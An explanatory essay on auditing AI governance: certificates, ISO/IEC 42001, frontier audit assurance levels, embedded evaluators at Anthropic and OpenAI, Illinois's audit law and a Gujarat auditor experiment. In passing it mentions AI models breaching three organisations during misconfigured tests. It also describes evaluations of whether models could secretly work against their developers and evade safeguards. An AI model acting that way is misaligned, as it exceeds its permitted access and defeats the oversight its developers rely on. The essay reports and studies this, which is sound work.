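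McKinsey's survey results suggest that many organisations had made someone senior responsible for AI governance, or at least that respondents believed so. They don't show how many organisations had a risk owner for each AI system. A chief executive who oversees AI governance in general may not know that a particular system, such as a claims model, exists. The survey is also more than two years old, and McKinsey had no inventories or minutes to check the answers against.

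As with developers' staff, a question about a specific power, such as "Who can switch off the AI system you use most?", would reveal more. Researchers could ask a manager and someone who uses the system every day separately, and see whether both name the same person.

### The burden on small deployers

Insurers have objected to the burden of these examinations since the first drafts. In comments on an early version, one trade group asked the NAIC to delete Exhibit D as "overly burdensome". The burden is also heavier for small insurers. If an examination takes 200 hours of staff time, it would occupy one employee for about five weeks, which matters far more to an insurer with 20 employees than to one with 5,000.

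Regulators have responded by letting examiners ask for less. Examiners can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI is limited or low-risk. They can accept answers the insurer has already given to another state, and version 7.0 lets them exclude simple, transparent models they already review when approving prices. Exhibit D remains but now covers only the data used in high-risk models.

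An employer's size is a poor reason for a complete exemption, because a rejected applicant loses the same job whether the employer has 15 staff or 15,000. It makes more sense to match the paperwork to what the AI is used for. A small employer that uses AI to draft advertisements needs very little, but one that uses it to reject candidates should at least keep a one-page record of which tool it uses, who can switch it off, how candidates can object and when someone last checked the results.

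Small deployers have less bargaining power with their vendors. A large insurer can refuse to buy a model unless the vendor shares its test results, but a 20-person insurer probably has to accept the standard contract. Version 7.0 lets examiners ask both insurers how they get enough evidence to monitor the risk, and the smaller one may not have a good answer.

Sharing evidence would reduce the cost. New York City already lets several employers rely on the same audit of a vendor's tool in some circumstances, and a certificate could serve a similar purpose. But the vendor can only provide evidence about the model, so each deployer would still have to show what its own reviewers do with the results. The 20-person insurer may have only one reviewer, who also has other duties.

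## How audits and certificates test governance commitments

A vendor that wants to reassure the 20-person insurer might send it a risk assessment, an audit report, an assurance opinion or a certificate. A risk assessment may be only the vendor's evaluation of itself, although people often use the four terms interchangeably.

Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, distinguishes risk assessment, audit and assurance. In a risk assessment, an organisation works out what could go wrong with its own AI systems, how likely it is and how much it would matter. In an audit, someone independent of the work gathers evidence on whether a system or its governance meets defined criteria. Assurance is the formal opinion that a qualified outsider then gives to the people who will rely on it. Certification is a similar statement, usually from a specialised company, that a product or a way of managing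 it meets a published standard.

Accountants can give assurance on AI under ISAE 3000, an international standard for opinions on matters other than past financial results. The standard allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does about as much work as in a financial audit and states that the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. A buyer who skims the opinion could easily mistake one for the other.

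### Auditing the power to stop a release

A developer might claim that its head of safety can stop a release. An auditor would first restate this so that records could contradict it, for example: "This year, no model reached customers without the head of safety's prior written approval, unless the chief executive overruled her in writing and told the board's risk committee before the launch." The auditor could then test that statement in six steps.

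| Step | What the auditor does | A failure it could reveal | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Reads the document that gives her the power | It covers new models but not major updates | Design |
| Reporting line | Finds out who sets her pay and who can dismiss her | The head of product decides her bonus | Design |
| Technical power | Watches an engineer try to release a harmless test model without her approval | The release goes through | Design, and operation on one day |
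| Decision records | Compares every release with her dated approvals | She approved one model the day after its launch | Operation |
| Interviews | Asks engineers and managers separately who can stop a release | Most of them name the head of product | Operation, but weakly |
| A contested case | Reconstructs a release that she considered stopping | The chief executive never saw her objection | Operation |

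For the technical test, the auditor also needs a list of everyone who can bypass the approval step. Companies often keep emergency accounts for this purpose, and may have good reasons to. But if 30 engineers can use one, the approver's power depends on their restraint. The auditor can check the logs to see whether anyone used such an account during the year.

The auditor should take the list of releases from the server logs, not from the folder of approvals. A release that the head of safety never heard about would have no file in that folder, so an auditor who checked only the files would miss it.

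Interviews share some of the limits of climate surveys, but they help auditors decide what to examine. An engineer might mention a launch in March that "nearly didn't happen", which would give the auditor a contested case to look into.

That case may be more informative than the other five steps together. Suppose the head of safety drafted an objection in March, spoke to the chief executive by telephone and approved the release an hour later. Her charter, reporting line and dated approval would all pass the audit. If a new test result arrived during that hour, the system worked. If the only change was that the chief executive was annoyed, she had the power to stop the release but didn't feel able to use it.

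If the person who can stop a release has never considered doing so, the auditor could run a drill in which she receives a realistic but invented bad result a week before a launch. The drill would show whether people know the procedure, but less about whether they would follow it when a delay cost real money.

### How many records are enough

An auditor can't read every decision at a company that makes thousands. Suppose 5% of decisions lack a proper approval. The chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 0.95, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.95ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be at most 5%, so that a failure rate of 5% would have shown up with 95% confidence:

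0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The auditor therefore needs 59 clean records, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule for the insurer's claims. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 clean records. If one of the 59 is faulty, the auditor can't replace it and still claim the same confidence.

These numbers apply to a very large pool of decisions. If staff dismissed only 200 alerts in the year, 51 clean records would be enough, because the sample would cover about a quarter of the pool.

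A developer with six releases a year has too few for sampling, so the auditor must examine all six. An auditor who checked only three at random would have a 50% chance of missing a single unapproved release. Checking all six shows whether each release that year was approved, as long as the records are genuine, but it is much weaker evidence about the following year. A procedure that fails 5% of the time would still produce six clean releases in about 74% of years, since 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. Even one that fails 20% of the time would do so in about 26% of years.

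The auditor can learn more from smaller decisions that depend on the same authority. The head of safety may also be responsible for approving updates, exceptions to testing rules, and the use of unreleased models inside the company. If managers regularly skip her approval for these, six clean launches are weaker evidence of her authority.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the companies that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main standard for certifying how organisations manage AI. It applies to developers and deployers of any size. It covers the management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work.

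Four of its requirements concern accountability. Top management must show leadership, which includes setting an AI policy and providing resources. It must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and tell people in the organisation who holds them. The organisation must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, using objective and impartial auditors. Top management must review the whole system periodically and keep a record of the results.

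An annex lists 38 controls, including a process for reporting concerns. An organisation can leave out controls it considers irrelevant, but must justify this in a document called a statement of applicability.

Certification does not require anyone to have a veto. A developer could meet the requirement on roles by documenting that the head of safety advises and the head of product decides. The certifier would check that staff understood and followed that arrangement, but would not judge whether it was wise.

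Certification usually has two stages. In the first, the certifier reads the organisation's documents and judges whether it is ready, which is mostly a test of design. In the second, the certifier interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the documents, which gives some evidence of operation. The organisation must deal with any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit every year.

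Certifiers must meet standards too. A general one, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from selling advice on management systems to the organisations they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including that certifiers use people who understand AI well enough to judge how an organisation manages it, and that they allow enough time for the audit. This should make it harder to send someone who can only check that documents exist. But the organisation still chooses and pays its certifier.

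A buyer should read a certificate's scope before relying on it, because the certificate might cover a vendor's chatbot but not the claims model that an insurer wants. Certification also does not show by itself that a provider complies with Article 17 of the EU's AI Act. Europe is drafting a separate standard for that article.

Certification also doesn't test whether a particular model is safe, whether the organisation accepts too much risk, or what happens when the chief executive wants to launch. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but its models still breached three organisations during the misconfigured tests of 2026. The certifier may have done its job well, because sound procedures for managing AI don't guarantee that someone will check a partner's network settings on a particular day.

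### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic planned to have an outsider review about once a year whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would not cover outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a safety assessment on time but would have no mandate to say that the assessment was wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader audit, in which auditors would verify companies' claims and also judge their systems and practices against regulations and good practice elsewhere in the industry. The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it and testing the model alone would miss a bad decision process. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers.

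The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

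An auditor checking how much power the head of safety has might, at a low assurance level, have to accept the approvals the company hands over. At AAL-2, the auditor could also expect governance records and staff interviews. The auditor could rule out tampering with the logs only at the highest level.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. If the head of safety starts reporting to the head of product in May, an April audit opinion on her independence is out of date, even if the certificate does not expire for another two years. They suggest periodic in-depth reviews of governance and culture, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

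Several of the paper's authors have some interest in demand for such audits because they work for organisations that could sell or carry them out. The four levels are still useful to a sceptic, since a company that advertises an "independent audit" would have to specify how much the auditor took on trust.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

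Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

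METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. Anthropic would therefore risk a public complaint if it used a redaction to hide an embarrassing fact.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

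Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

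OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators get access to some internal resources, depending on the assessment, rather than an employee's general access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitment to outside evaluation under the White House Accord, a less demanding promise than Altman's.

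Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

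These studies of models are valuable, but OpenAI describes the first phase as focused on alignment and safeguards, so outsiders will probably not learn from them whether OpenAI's leadership listens to its Safety Advisory Group.

One of Apollo's terms would also make such an audit difficult. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had pressed a colleague to drop an objection, and nobody had written anything down, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

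### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further than any voluntary scheme by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as unique to Illinois, though the law otherwise broadly follows those of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Auditors would call this a move from design to operating effectiveness.

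The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement that the developer follow its own safety framework. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could hardly assess empowerment without asking whether the head of safety can stop a release, and none of the other laws on frontier developers requires an outsider to ask this.

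The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law has some weak points. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, so a vague framework will be easier to pass. The state has a right to see the report, but it may be redacted. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

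California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. This would complement a law like Illinois's, which requires auditors to be competent but creates no register of competent auditors. It is unclear whether the bill survived the 2026 session.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

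| Scheme | Who chooses the outsider? | Who controls publication? | Does it test the power to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation | The organisation decides whether to share the audit report | Only if the organisation's own rules include that power |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | It could, because METR may report on Anthropic's practices |
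| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on what staff tell it | It isn't part of the planned assessment |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted copy | Yes, through the assessment of senior staff |

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In all four schemes, the organisation being examined chooses its examiner. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for their paper *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

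The rules included sensible safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike them off for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) per audit, typically less than it would have cost to do the audit properly. Some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

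The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four features:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

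The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants too, so they could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. That share fell to about 5% under the new system.

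Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mostly punishing extreme violations. The regulator cut off power or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are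 capped.

This is rare evidence that better audits can reduce harm as well as improve paperwork. It also suggests that Illinois's independence rules are weaker than they look, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result may still want the developer to hire it again next year.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The researchers tested the four features as a package, so nobody can tell which of them had the most effect. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. One obvious difference is that a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument, whereas in AI two honest auditors could read the same interview notes and disagree about whether a head of safety has real authority.

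A second team can repeat some parts of a governance audit. For example, it can check whether an approval came before a launch, or try again to release a test model without approval. A regulator could have someone redo a randomly chosen fifth of these checks. If an auditor had falsified ten of them, the chance that the second team would miss all ten is about 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so even this modest amount of rechecking would put a dishonest auditor at serious risk of being caught.

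The small number of auditors is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment would make little difference. Frontier auditors also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients, which would suit developers better than a new auditor every year.

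Large developers could pay into a central fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor and set the fee. This would remove the auditor's main reason to please the developer, even if only three auditors were available.

The full package suits deployers better because hundreds of employers and insurers use similar tools, and many firms could check them. New York City could randomly assign auditors to the employers covered by its hiring law and repeat some of the tests. It might then learn whether nearly all the published ratios are above 0.8 because the tools are fair or because auditors give clients the results they want.

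The last step is the regulator's response to the audit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. A truthful audit of an AI developer would probably change less if the worst consequence were a small fine.

### Secrecy, scarce auditors and box-ticking

Developers have reason to keep secrets, since leaks could help rivals copy their training methods or attackers exploit their models' weaknesses. But a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Their argument is persuasive about access but less so about publication, because readers still have to trust conclusions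 whose evidence they can't see.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for withholding evidence about governance than for withholding technical details. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from knowing when the head of safety approved it and whether anyone overruled her. A developer that redacts such facts should have to give a specific reason.

The objection that there are too few auditors is harder to answer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois timetable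 leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Legara adds that knowledge of AI is still uneven among professional auditors.

Six people could examine all six of a developer's releases and interview those who made the decisions, though they couldn't check everything. Much of that work involves reading meeting minutes and access logs, and accounting firms employ many people who can do this. A mixed team could save its few machine learning experts for judging whether the test results supported the decisions.

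A small market also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Researchers may hope for a job at the company they are examining, and a company may want to buy its evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire, which turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, although these would shrink an already small pool of experts.

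Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including measurement standards, a clear allocation of responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, she warned, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filled in every box on the form, but the regulator didn't believe their reports, so its review was mostly a formality. The reform gave auditors a reason to tell the truth and made it likely that someone would notice if they didn't, without adding reporting requirements.

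A developer could do something similar before any law requires it. Its board, rather than its chief executive, could hire the auditor for a fixed term of several years, let the auditor choose which cases to examine, and hire a second firm to repeat some of the work. The board would also need to decide in advance what happens after a bad result. For example, if the auditor finds that one of six releases went ahead without approval, the next launch could wait until the auditor has confirmed that the emergency account that allowed the release no longer works.
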